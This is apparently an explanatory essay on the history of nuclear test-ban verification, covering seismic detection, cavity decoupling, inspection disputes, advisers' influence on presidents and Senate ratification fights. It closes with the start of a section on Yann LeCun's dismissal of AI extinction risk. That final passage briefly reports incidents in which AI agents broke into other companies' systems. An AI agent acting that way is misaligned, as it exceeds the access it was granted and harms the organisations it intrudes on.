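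### Hardtack II

In October 1958, just before a voluntary halt to testing began, the United States carried out the Hardtack II tests in Nevada. Eight of the explosions were underground, and two of them, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons), produced usable seismic records. American seismologists then lowered their estimate of the Rainier test's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. They also found that they could read the first motion only if it was three times as large as the noise, instead of twice as large, as they had assumed.

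On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, that the number of earthquakes resembling an explosion of a given size might be ten to fifteen times higher than they had thought. Penney's network would reach its 90 per cent mark at about 20 kilotons instead of five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

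The sceptics were right that the Geneva experts had claimed too much. The experts had relied on one explosion and one method, first motion, which turned out to be very unreliable. But the new estimates rested on only two more explosions and were further from the truth. Romney put the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more at about 20,000 a year, but the later count was about 7,500. He expected a dense network to detect events reliably only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5, but less dense networks now do so down to between 3 and 3.5. By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales write, it was apparent that almost no earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China could pass for a five-kiloton explosion.

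Soviet delegates at first refused to discuss the Hardtack data because the seismometers were not the kind the Conference of Experts had specified. They made better objections late in 1959. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the Logan and Blanca explosions were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. The Americans had also averaged in readings from the zone where P-waves arrive weak, which lowered the estimated magnitudes of the explosions and so raised the estimated number of earthquakes that resembled them.

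Meanwhile a panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner, with Bethe and Romney among its members, looked for ways to improve the network. According to the US State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, the panel proposed 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, and unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions. It also recommended studying the slow waves that travel along the Earth's surface, which its members thought could identify at least a quarter of the earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more, and perhaps many more. The panel's January 1959 report expressly left out the possibility of concealment.

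### Decoupling

Albert Latter, who had written with Teller on the need for tests, soon suggested a way to conceal them. In an ordinary underground test, the device is packed tightly in rock. The explosion crushes the surrounding rock and pushes it permanently outwards, which produces strong P-waves. Latter proposed setting off the device in a cavity so large that the hot gas would spread out before it pressed on the walls. The pressure would then be low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less energy would leave as seismic waves. He calculated that this method, called decoupling, could reduce the signal by a factor of as much as 300.

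The Berkner panel thought a factor of ten more likely. Bethe, who wanted a ban, helped Latter present the theory to Soviet scientists in Geneva late in 1959. He later wrote that they seemed stunned by an idea that implied they would cheat on a massive scale. They conceded that the theory was valid but said nobody had shown it would work in practice. British experiments with TNT seemed to support it, and so did Cowboy, an American series of chemical explosions in salt, although the reduction was less than 300-fold. Critics also wondered whether rock that did not behave elastically would spoil the effect. Latter, Martinelli and colleagues (1960), in *The effect of plasticity on decoupling of underground explosions*, calculated that this would make no difference if the cavity was large enough.

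The United States tested the idea on 3 December 1966 by exploding a 0.38-kiloton nuclear device, Sterling, in a Mississippi salt dome. The device was in a cavity of about 17 metres' radius left two years earlier by a 5.3-kiloton explosion called Salmon. The signal was about 70 times weaker than a tightly packed explosion of the same yield would have produced, and seismologists still use that figure for full decoupling in salt. The first analysis suggested that the cavity had not behaved as the theory predicted. *Sterling revisited* traced this to a mistake in handling the noise, and Denny and Goodman (1990) confirmed that the response had been close to the theory.

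To see what this means for a cheat, take a five-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site. Richards and Zavales give a formula for that site, which seismologists published in 1992:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The logarithm of 5 is about 0.70, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.52, or 4.97. If a cavity cuts the effective yield 70-fold, the explosion looks like one of 71 tons and its magnitude falls to about 3.6. With Latter's factor of 300, it looks like one of 17 tons and its magnitude is about 3.1.

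The calculation assumes a particular test site and applies the factor to the yield. Nevada's rock sends out weaker signals, and the magnitude formula there is 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield). Latter's factor of 300 and Sterling's 70, however, describe the loss of signal. Since magnitude is a logarithm of the signal, a 70-fold loss lowers it by 1.85 units and a 300-fold loss by 2.48. By the Semipalatinsk formula, a 70-fold loss of signal is equivalent to cutting the yield almost 290-fold.

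| Five-kiloton explosion | Semipalatinsk, yield cut | Semipalatinsk, signal cut | Nevada, yield cut | Nevada, signal cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed in rock | 4.97 | 4.97 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Reduced 70-fold | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Reduced 300-fold | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The lowest values are rough because they come from extending the formulas to very small explosions. But all the decoupled values lie below magnitude 4, the best that Romney expected of a dense network in 1959, so Latter had found a real way to cheat.

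Hiding a test in a cavity would have been laborious. The cavity's diameter has to grow with the cube root of the yield, so at Sterling's depth a five-kiloton test would need a hole about 80 metres across. A country would have to remove more than half a million tons of salt without attracting attention. The Americans struggled to build a cavity even in the open. In 1962 they planned one for a shot of only 100 tons, at a cost of $3.2 million, and by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it. Sterling went ahead because Salmon had already made a cavity, but Salmon was an ordinary explosion that a foreign network could have recorded. The Soviet Union also reused a cavity at Azgir in Kazakhstan, where it exploded a device in 1976 in the space left by a 1971 test. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* compares the two pairs of tests.

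### The magnitude threshold

On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only the tests it thought it could police, which were tests in the air and under water, and underground tests above magnitude 4.75. Its experts believed magnitude 4.75 was equivalent to 19 or 20 kilotons. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold, on condition that everyone also stopped smaller tests for the time being. The British negotiator, David Ormsby-Gore, disagreed with the whole idea, according to the US State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

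A limit of magnitude 4.75 would have restricted Soviet tests much more tightly than American ones, because that magnitude turned out to mean about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only about 2.5 at Semipalatinsk. There was a hint of this in March 1960, when the Soviet Union set off 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and reported that the waves were as strong as those of a five-kiloton nuclear explosion under Nevada conditions. Richards and Zavales consider the report credible today, but Latter said at the time that he did not accept it because the Russians had given no confirming details. In 1961 the Plowshare explosion Gnome produced larger signals from three kilotons in salt than Logan had from five kilotons in Nevada.

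Gnome also gave the sceptics new evidence. Seismologists calculated that the explosion was about 130 kilometres deep, when it was really about 350 metres down. Under the rules Moscow had proposed, an event at the calculated depth would have counted as an earthquake. The calculated location was so inaccurate that the explosion fell outside the area inspectors could have searched. Corrections for local rock can fix such errors, but nobody had yet worked them out for most of the Soviet Union.

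More explosions would have cleared up much of this, but governments could not agree on how to hold them. Project Vela, the American research programme on detection, included small nuclear shots. The Soviet Union wanted assurance that these would not be weapons tests, so in 1960 the United States considered using old devices that Soviet scientists could open and examine. Members of Congress's Joint Committee first seemed to support this, then refused because they feared voters would see it as giving the Russians something for nothing, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. The Soviet suspicion had some basis, because the Pentagon planned to add experiments on weapons effects to some of the shots. *Seismograph diplomacy*, a historical study of the seismic networks, finds that by 1959 political aims were influencing both countries' scientific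 arguments.

### How many inspections?

No network could identify every event, so the negotiators argued over how many on-site inspections to allow. In 1961 the United States wanted twenty a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. By then Vela was producing better data. In 1962 American experts cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to 40, and expected to identify all but 10 to 15 of them. That winter the Americans came down to between eight and ten inspections, but Khrushchev would accept two or three. The two sides also disagreed about the number of unmanned recording stations on Soviet soil. Washington might have settled for seven, and Moscow agreed to three. The private talks ended on 31 January 1963 without a deal.

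A simple calculation shows how much the number of inspections mattered. Suppose that 15 earthquakes a year remain unidentified and that the Soviet Union hides one explosion among them. If inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise an explosion when they visit one, three inspections have about a 19 per cent chance of finding it, and ten have about 63 per cent. If it hides five explosions, three inspections have a 60 per cent chance of catching at least one, and ten have 98 per cent. Real inspectors would do better than chance, because they would start with events in places that seldom have earthquakes. But they could also miss an explosion, as Gnome showed.

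Seismologists can supply numbers like these, but seismology cannot determine whether a one-in-five risk of exposure would deter Khrushchev, or how much a single secret test would be worth to him. In 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, estimated that the proposed network could detect explosions of 1.5 to 3 kilotons in Nevada's volcanic rock and 10 to 20 kilotons in loose gravel. Nitze warned that the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapons design with tests below those limits. Bethe's panel of 1958 had judged the risks of a monitored ban small and the political gains large. The panels differed partly on technical matters, but each conclusion also depended on a judgement about which risk was worse.

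The question of whether detection could be foolproof was easily confused with the question of whether to test. In December 1959 Harold Brown, who was advising the delegation in Geneva, reported to John McCone, Strauss's successor at the AEC, that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should resume testing. Foolproof detection was impossible and still is, but it didn't follow that the United States should resume testing, because continued testing carried risks too, as Rabi had warned Eisenhower.

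The most damaging surprise of these years came in September 1961, when the Soviet Union broke off the voluntary halt with its largest series of tests up to then. Another panel under Bethe concluded that the Soviets had done much of the preliminary research during the halt. Neither seismometers nor inspectors looking for explosions would have detected that research.

In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and banned tests in the air, in the sea and in space. They put no inspections in the treaty, since each country could monitor those places with its own instruments.

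### What seismologists learned later

More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades, and they gave seismologists the data that the negotiators had lacked. The best method proved to be one that the Berkner panel had listed in 1959, comparing the P-wave with the surface waves. In 1963 James Brune and colleagues, using more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions, found that most of the earthquakes made surface waves five to ten times larger than those of any explosion whose faster waves were the same size. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s this method had given the United States the monitoring capability it had wanted in 1963. They also estimate that Penney's network, which nobody built, would have worked down to about magnitude 3, for reasons the experts at Geneva had not foreseen. That would have been a tenfold improvement on the magnitude 4 that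 the Americans had asked for.

The dispute lasted so long partly because the main evidence about how to detect explosions came from explosions, which the talks were meant to stop. Research money had also been short. Before 1960, basic seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national funding, and the Berkner panel recommended some $18 million a year for improvements alone. But better instruments could not satisfy people who wanted certainty, because a network that could identify explosions of one size could still miss smaller or better hidden ones.

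### What today's network can detect

The 1996 treaty created a worldwide monitoring system, which will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete. On 17 February, the treaty's organisation in Vienna reported that 307 were operating and that the system could identify explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb (CTBTO, 2026). Its head, Robert Floyd, acknowledged in April that confidence falls sharply below that level, according to Rudaw. Stations detect weaker signals in many places, but these may not be enough to show what caused them. A five-kiloton test that produced a signal like that of a 71-ton explosion would be well below the 500-ton level.

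A current dispute concerns a similarly weak signal. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at Lop Nor on 22 June 2020, and alleged that China had decoupled it. An American official put the magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Under the Semipalatinsk formula, that corresponds to about five tons, or nearly 400 tons if a cavity had cut the effective yield 70-fold. The formula is unreliable for signals this small, and both estimates assume that the event was an explosion. The CTBTO found two tiny events 12 seconds apart and said that it could not determine their cause from that data alone. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, told NPR (2026) that the mix of waves was consistent with an explosion, but the signal was weak and came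 from a single station, so he could not rule out a natural event.

Inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force, but nine of the countries that must ratify it first have still not done so. In November 2026 about 250 experts practised an inspection in the Namibian desert, the organisation's third such exercise (Africanews, *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). The United States is still working on Latter's problem, and on 30 September it set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled explosions (Reuters, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect*).

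## How did presidents and senators choose between the scientists?

On 9 August 1957, six weeks after Teller and Lawrence described the clean bomb to him, Eisenhower told Strauss and Dulles that a disarmament agreement should suspend tests for 24 months instead of 12, which was longer than his advisers wanted. Strauss repeated his warning about the laboratories. Strauss (1957) recorded in *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* that Eisenhower thought him unduly pessimistic and said there had been enough "public policy making by scientists". Strauss did not note which scientists Eisenhower meant, but the remark came straight after the point about the laboratories, so it probably covered Teller and Lawrence. Eisenhower risked little by offering the longer suspension, because it depended on other terms that Dulles expected Moscow to refuse.

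### Asking for a common view

On 29 October Rabi brought the White House findings from the government's Science Advisory Committee, mainly about defence against Soviet missiles. The committee proposed exploding a 100-kiloton weapon more than 100,000 feet up, within several miles of an incoming warhead. This would set off the warhead too early, so it would produce only a small explosion. The method relied on the suspected defect in Soviet warheads, which was also why Rabi raised the idea of a halt to tests.

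Rabi told Eisenhower that accepting Teller's and Lawrence's views had been a great mistake. Eisenhower answered that he thought both men were eminent in their field, and everyone in the room agreed. He then asked whether the rival groups respected each other. According to the State Department's record, Rabi said only that they had known each other for twenty years or more. Eisenhower could not check the physics, so he was trying to find out whether he could discount one of the groups, but Rabi's answer did not help him.

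Eisenhower told the AEC's scientists and the others to meet and agree on a common view. This made sense if they disagreed about facts, such as the state of Soviet warheads. But agreement among physicists could not solve a problem he had already raised. The United States had just rejected Stassen's proposal for an early halt, and he did not see how he could explain a sudden reversal to the public and the allies.

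The scientists still disagreed on 6 January 1958, when the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, discussed Stassen's new plan for a 24-month halt to nuclear tests. Their disagreement greatly concerned Eisenhower. He pointed out that Teller had doubted in *Foreign Affairs* that any inspection system would work, while Rabi was urging a halt if there was adequate inspection. According to the minutes (1958), Stassen apparently believed one group of scientists and Strauss followed the other.

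The scientists' dispute was only part of what divided the council. Strauss now conceded that a two-year halt would slow the laboratories without seriously setting them back, a much milder claim than he had made the previous April. Dulles said he might support Stassen's plan on technical and military grounds, but opposed it because a concession would look like weakness. Vice President Nixon asked why the Soviet Union wanted a halt so badly if the United States was ahead. Dulles supposed that the Soviets already had all the weapons they needed for an attack. Strauss thought they planned to cheat, and Stassen thought they feared the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. Each answer depended on Soviet intentions, which physicists were no better able to judge than anyone else.

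Eisenhower kept the existing policy for the time being and ordered three studies. Two were to estimate what the United States and the Soviet Union would each lose by stopping tests on given dates, and the third was to determine whether anyone could monitor a halt.

### A panel and a new adviser

A disarmament panel of the Science Advisory Committee had recommended the studies, and James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented its advice to the council. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Eisenhower had made Killian his special assistant for science and technology and moved the committee into the White House, where it became the President's Science Advisory Committee. Until then, Strauss had been Eisenhower's main adviser on atomic energy and could largely decide which nuclear scientists the President met. Killian could now write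 to the President directly. In *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower*, he set out the technical considerations bearing on the test talks and mentioned that he had not coordinated them with the State Department, the Pentagon or the AEC.

A single panel under Bethe carried out all three studies. Killian's panel drew on most of the agencies with a stake in the answer, which makes it less likely that Eisenhower had chosen panellists who already agreed. The US State Department's list of its ten members includes Harold Brown of Livermore, two Los Alamos scientists and officials from the Pentagon, the Air Force, the CIA and the AEC. Every member concurred in the report, which the panel sent in on 27 March (Bethe, Brown and Coiner, 1958).

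They managed this by not answering the question that mattered most to Eisenhower, whether a halt would be a net advantage or disadvantage to the United States. According to the State Department, the panel reported that it had not agreed on an answer and had not had time to assess the military effects in detail. The report went to the National Security Council without recommendations.

Killian's committee then discussed the report at an air base in Puerto Rico from 8 to 10 April and concluded that a halt soon after that summer's tests would be greatly to the country's technical advantage. The President's Science Advisory Committee (1959) lists both reports among its major actions. Eisenhower now had a technical report that both sides had signed and a recommendation from scientists he had appointed, although the laboratories had not endorsed the recommendation.

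Dulles, whose opinion Eisenhower valued most, changed his mind twice that spring. At a meeting on 24 March the government adopted neither of two papers on stopping tests. Strauss telephoned the next day to report that Dulles now agreed with him, according to *Memorandum for the Record by Goodpaster*. On 26 April Dulles brought together four outside advisers, none of them a scientist: the retired generals Alfred Gruenther and Walter Bedell Smith, Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defence, and the lawyer John McCloy. Strauss, Killian and Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, put their cases to them.

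Dulles reported the result to Eisenhower in a State Department (1958) memorandum. The four advisers accepted that more tests would improve American weapons, though Killian had argued persuasively that they would help the Soviet Union more. But they thought the military gains were slight and the political losses might end in the country's "moral isolation". Dulles recommended a conditional halt after the current tests, adding that Strauss and Quarles might not wholly agree. The advisers didn't have to decide which physicists were right, because they thought the military stakes were small either way.

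Opponents of a full halt proposed partial limits instead. On 7 May the AEC's General Advisory Committee, which had opposed the hydrogen bomb under Oppenheimer in 1949, proposed moving most tests underground. It also proposed limiting the fission yield of Western tests in the air to one megaton a year, if the Russians accepted a similar limit. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958), the committee thought this would be so small a sacrifice that the United States might keep to it for some time even if the Russians did not. Most members wanted to make this offer first, and thought the government could stop all above-ground tests for about two years if necessary. The committee agreed unanimously that going further would seriously endanger national security.

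In July Libby and Teller sent Washington two plans for limiting tests. According to the State Department's summary, they hoped to keep public opinion from forcing a complete halt. Dulles reacted badly. McCone later explained in *Letter From McCone to Gray* that the experts in Geneva were already studying a complete suspension when he put the plans forward. He also noted that the second plan resembled a proposal by Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee to give up tests in the atmosphere. The partial treaty of 1963, which Teller opposed, did much the same.

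Eisenhower left room for both sides that summer. In June he approved the AEC's testing plans but told Strauss that his approval was not final unless Dulles agreed (Dulles 1958, *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss*). On 10 July he told Dulles that he was inclined to let the AEC add whatever tests it and the Pentagon really needed, since a political decision was probably near (Greene 1958, *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*). A State Department record of an August meeting on when to announce a halt lists Killian among those present and nobody from the AEC.

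On 22 August, the day after the experts finished in Geneva, Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year once negotiations began. The talks opened on 31 October, and the moratorium followed after both sides rushed through a last round of tests. It had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it in September 1961.

### Judging advisers by their past

Early in October 1958 Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's national security adviser, and Goodpaster drove from Las Vegas to the Nevada Test Site with Teller. According to Gray's *Note From Gray to Goodpaster*, Teller said that the scientists agreed about the facts but interpreted them differently, and he thought their interpretations depended in individual cases largely on motives. He thought any moratorium would be bad for the United States. If there had to be one, he suggested banning only tests that inspectors could police, which meant those in the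 air and at sea, and larger ones underground.

The next day they spoke to Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos. He wanted experiments to continue too, but he thought the American lead in weapons design did not matter, because Soviet bombs could already destroy the largest American cities.

Goodpaster then wrote his own assessment, which Gray filed with the notes. He saw no clear technical advantage to either country in a halt but, with some reservation, a considerable military disadvantage to the United States. He listed foreign opinion, the hope of further disarmament and the wishes of influential Americans as reasons for a halt. He expected the government to present the outcome as a triumph whatever the true balance, and wrote that "at some level in government" someone had to recognise the truth.

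Goodpaster, Eisenhower's closest aide, also wrote that fallout was below the threshold at which genetic damage would appear. The National Academy of Sciences had assumed in 1956 that there was no such threshold. Goodpaster weighed everything else with care, but he treated one side's answer to this disputed scientific question as established.

In December Teller took his objections to Strauss, who had left the AEC that summer. Strauss summarized their talk of 10 December in a two-page note for his own files. According to Strauss (1958), in *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss*, Teller said that the three prime movers of a test halt, Rabi, Bethe and Bacher, were the same men who had "bitterly opposed the H-bomb program", and that their advice, "whether sincere or innocent", had been invariably wrong. The wording is Strauss's, but he introduced the attack with "He pointed out", meaning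 Teller.

Judging advisers by their record is reasonable if the record consists of predictions that turned out right or wrong. Opposing the hydrogen bomb was mostly a judgement about what the country ought to do, and the bomb's success did not prove that judgement wrong. And Bethe had gone on to help design the bomb. Rabi's prediction that nobody could test such a bomb unnoticed was correct for the tests of the 1950s.

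Teller had a better case on detection. He reminded Strauss that he had warned in July that the American delegation to the Geneva experts was overconfident, and the Hardtack II tests had just confirmed this. But according to Strauss's note, Teller said that tests as large as 20 kilotons could pass undetected, when the difficulty was telling them from earthquakes. Teller's record also included his promises about the clean bomb. Anyone choosing between the two groups by their records would have found mistakes on both sides.

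Teller also worried that he could no longer reach the President. In 1957 Strauss and Congress's Joint Committee had brought him into the Oval Office. Now he expected the White House staff to pass any letter from him to Killian, who might give Eisenhower only a brief and disparaging version of it. Strauss, remembering what Rabi had said about Teller and Lawrence, thought Teller was probably right and suggested sending the letter through Goodpaster. Teller was prepared to resign as director of Livermore to speak publicly, and was due to see Nixon that afternoon. Strauss also recorded that Captain Morse, an official who joined the conversation, complained that McCone had apparently given up the fight and that the AEC's staff had left policy to the State Department.

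Officials also tried to keep disagreement private. Three days before the Geneva talks opened, Dulles told Thomas Murray, a former AEC commissioner who was going with the delegation, that the country could not risk appearing divided. Murray wanted to stop large tests and continue small ones. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1958), he promised not to speak out and to tell Senator Gore privately when he disagreed.

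### The hearings of 1963

By 1963 the moratorium had collapsed, and pressure on both sides for more tests had helped to shape the partial treaty (National Security Archive, 2003). The treaty needed approval from two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 opponents could defeat it. The Foreign Relations Committee held long hearings in August, and members of the armed services and atomic energy committees took part.

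*Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists Teller, Strauss and John Foster, the director of Livermore, as the main opponents among the witnesses. FAS was not neutral, since it supported the treaty and sent two witnesses. Supporters included Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence; Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who now chaired the AEC; and George Kistiakowsky, who had succeeded Killian as Eisenhower's science adviser. Bradbury, York and Brown also testified for the treaty. Brown, who had advised resuming tests in 1959, now directed research at the Pentagon. York and Brown were two of the four people who had directed Livermore by then, and the other two, Teller and Foster, opposed the treaty.

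Teller testified that there was a good chance the Soviet Union had gained a "decisive lead" in its tests of 1961 and 1962. He thought Khrushchev was willing to sign because he had learned how to defend against missiles and wanted to stop the Americans from learning it too. Senator Long asked what would happen if the Soviets built a missile defence and broke the treaty just long enough to prove that the defence worked. Teller replied that they could renounce the treaty in a day and set off 100 or 500 explosions in the following week, while the United States would be lucky to begin meaningful tests within three months. If the results satisfied the Soviets, he said, they would have "won the world". He also predicted that the treaty would weaken American alliances.

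McNamara agreed that the Soviet Union was ahead in weapons of tens of megatons. He said that the United States was clearly superior below a few megatons, the range that mattered for its Minuteman and Polaris missiles, and that the treaty would prolong this lead. The opponents gave four reasons for more tests, and the government's witnesses answered each one.

| What opponents wanted tests for | How supporters answered |
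|---|---|
| Building very large bombs, as the Soviet Union had | The United States could have done so in the 1950s and repeatedly chose not to, because smaller weapons destroy more targets for the same resources |
| Finding out whether missile silos would survive an attack | Large numbers of missiles, wide spacing and cautious design make up for the uncertainty, and the Soviet Union knows no more |
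| Developing a defence against missiles | Most of the difficulty lies in radar and computing, and the laboratories can develop the warheads underground |
| Making sure that American warheads could get through a Soviet defence | The laboratories can test the effects of radiation underground, though not fully those of blast, and no American test would reveal how a Soviet defence worked |

The opponents had a valid point about blast, but York argued that the gap in knowledge mattered little because missiles would easily beat defences in any race between them. Kistiakowsky answered Teller's fear of a sudden breakout by noting that a typical weapon system took three to eight years to develop, so a few months' delay in resuming tests would hardly matter. This was a strong reply about new weapons, but it answered Teller's scenario less fully, because there the Soviets had already built their system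 and needed only to show that it worked.

FAS reported that many senators were perplexed when scientists contradicted each other. Several technical witnesses tried to help by pointing out that Teller had spent his career on bombs, not on missile-defence radar and guidance. That was relevant to one of his claims but not to his views on alliances, a subject outside the other physicists' expertise too.

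A senator defending the treaty on the floor used a simpler method: he counted the witnesses on each side. He said that all but one of the witnesses before the committee thought the advantages outweighed the risks. The exception was Teller, of whom he said "Dr. Teller is Dr. Teller", according to the record in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963). The senator undercounted the opponents, since Foster and Strauss had also opposed the treaty.

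### What the votes cost

Because the treaty allowed underground tests, the senators did not have to settle the dispute over earthquakes. Brown told them that a cheat could not count on hiding an atmospheric test of more than one kiloton. Nobody at the hearings made a technical case for on-site inspections. The treaty also dealt with the public's main complaint, fallout, because a ban on tests in the air would stop adding to the strontium-90 in milk. American milk contained almost twice as much strontium-90 in May 1963 as a year earlier, though still far less than the official limit.

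The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, found military disadvantages in the treaty but not serious enough ones to reject it. They attached four conditions, which became known as the safeguards:

- a comprehensive programme of underground tests
- continued support to keep the weapons laboratories strong
- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty
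- better means of detecting Soviet tests

Almost nobody questioned the need for these, although some technical witnesses doubted that the treaty itself called for much more spending. The administration promised more underground tests than it had planned for the coming year. Kennedy repeated the commitments in a letter of 10 September to Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, the Senate's party leaders.

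The committee voted 16 to 1 for the treaty. A rival report from John Stennis's subcommittee of the Armed Services Committee warned of serious, perhaps formidable, disadvantages, but Dirksen announced his support for the treaty on the day the report appeared. Henry Jackson, who had admired the clean bomb, reluctantly supported the treaty. On 24 September the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, leaving the opponents 15 votes short of the 34 they needed to block it.

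The safeguards gave the military and the laboratories much of what they feared losing without settling any scientific question, so a senator who half believed Teller could still vote for the treaty. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Several witnesses worried that the treaty might speed up the arms race, because the administration had promised so much preparation to get it ratified.

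In 1958 Teller had proposed something close to this treaty to Gray, a ban limited to tests that inspectors could police. He had also told Gray that atmospheric tests were important for studying the effects of weapons but not essential for developing them. The Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962 may have changed his mind. It is also likely that the partial ban had appealed to him only as an alternative to a complete one, and that nobody was offering a complete one by 1963.

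### The laboratory directors in 1978 and 1999

Jimmy Carter wanted to ban all tests, and negotiations with Britain and the Soviet Union began in 1977. By then the laboratories' main argument had shifted from new designs to reliability, the assurance that ageing weapons would still work. In June 1978 James Schlesinger, the secretary of energy, took the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, to see Carter. They told him they could not vouch for the weapons indefinitely without testing them.

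Agnew later said that he and Batzel had changed Carter's mind. During 1978 the American proposal did shrink from a ban with no time limit to one of five years, and then three. But Agnew was judging his own influence, and Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs were also pressing Carter. Carter also needed the military's support for a separate treaty limiting long-range missiles. The talks lapsed in 1980 without an agreement.

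Other weapons scientists contradicted the directors within weeks. In August Bradbury wrote to Carter with Richard Garwin, who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb, and Carson Mark, one of the Los Alamos members of Bethe's panel. They argued that technicians could keep the weapons reliable by inspecting them and remaking worn parts to the original design. These critics had to rely on a letter, while the directors had made their case in person, brought in by a cabinet member who agreed with them, as Strauss had brought in Teller and Lawrence in 1957.

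Bill Clinton worked harder to win over the laboratories before he signed the comprehensive treaty. In 1995 JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise the government on defence, reviewed what small tests could add and supported a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. When Clinton adopted that position in August, he said the laboratory directors had assured him they could maintain the arsenal without tests. He promised them a large programme of computing and experiments, called stockpile stewardship, which soon cost about $4.5 billion a year. He also said he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if his secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify an essential type of weapon.

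The Senate took up the treaty in October 1999. Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, firmly opposed it. According to Roll Call, he opened the committee's final hearing on the treaty by welcoming Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary. Weinberger and Schlesinger also opposed the treaty.

The three laboratory directors testified to the Armed Services Committee on 7 October. They were John Browne of Los Alamos, Bruce Tarter of Livermore and Paul Robinson of Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons. Tarter thought stewardship had an excellent chance of success if Congress kept paying for it. The senators asked whether the programme was certain to work, which no scientist could honestly have promised. None of the directors would guarantee it, and Robinson stressed that giving up tests meant living with uncertainty. Supporters of the treaty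 could accurately quote the directors' confidence, and opponents could accurately quote their doubts.

On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, and only four Republicans voted for it. Clinton had offered safeguards, as Kennedy had, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs supported him. But Kennedy had settled the terms with Dirksen and the Chiefs before the vote, and his treaty let the laboratories go on testing. Clinton had to persuade the laboratories, and the senators who trusted them, to give up test explosions for good.

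### Testing after October 2025

Despite the vote, the United States continued the testing moratorium it had begun in 1992. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea is the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion since. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted the same status as the United States.

On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump announced on social media that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. He did not say whether he meant explosions or missile tests, which all the nuclear powers carry out. A few days later Chris Wright, the energy secretary, whose department runs the laboratories, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin then asked his officials for proposals on possible preparations for Russian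 tests.

Finnemore and Sikkink judge a norm by the justifications people offer. Trump justified testing by saying that others were already doing it, and Wright quickly narrowed the instruction. In February 2026, the United States accused China of a secret test at Lop Nor. It was treating testing as misconduct, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought the norm was dead. But the accusation also gives the United States a justification for its own tests, because it can say that it is only matching China.

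The United States is one of nine countries holding up the treaty that would let inspectors visit Lop Nor, and the Senate has not voted on it since 1999.

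## What do AI researchers who dismiss extinction risk argue, and how has it held up?

Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 after twelve years, seven of them as its chief AI scientist. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was turning to more powerful language models under a new AI chief, Alexandr Wang. Language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules. They learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. LeCun thinks that language models alone will never reach human-level intelligence, and he founded AMI Labs in Paris to build an alternative. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, according to Capacity.

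Yann LeCun is also the most eminent scientist to dismiss extinction risk. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). His view was the same three years later, when he said in an interview that he did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In the article, the headline's "zero concerns" referred to that year's incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

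### Near zero, or unproven

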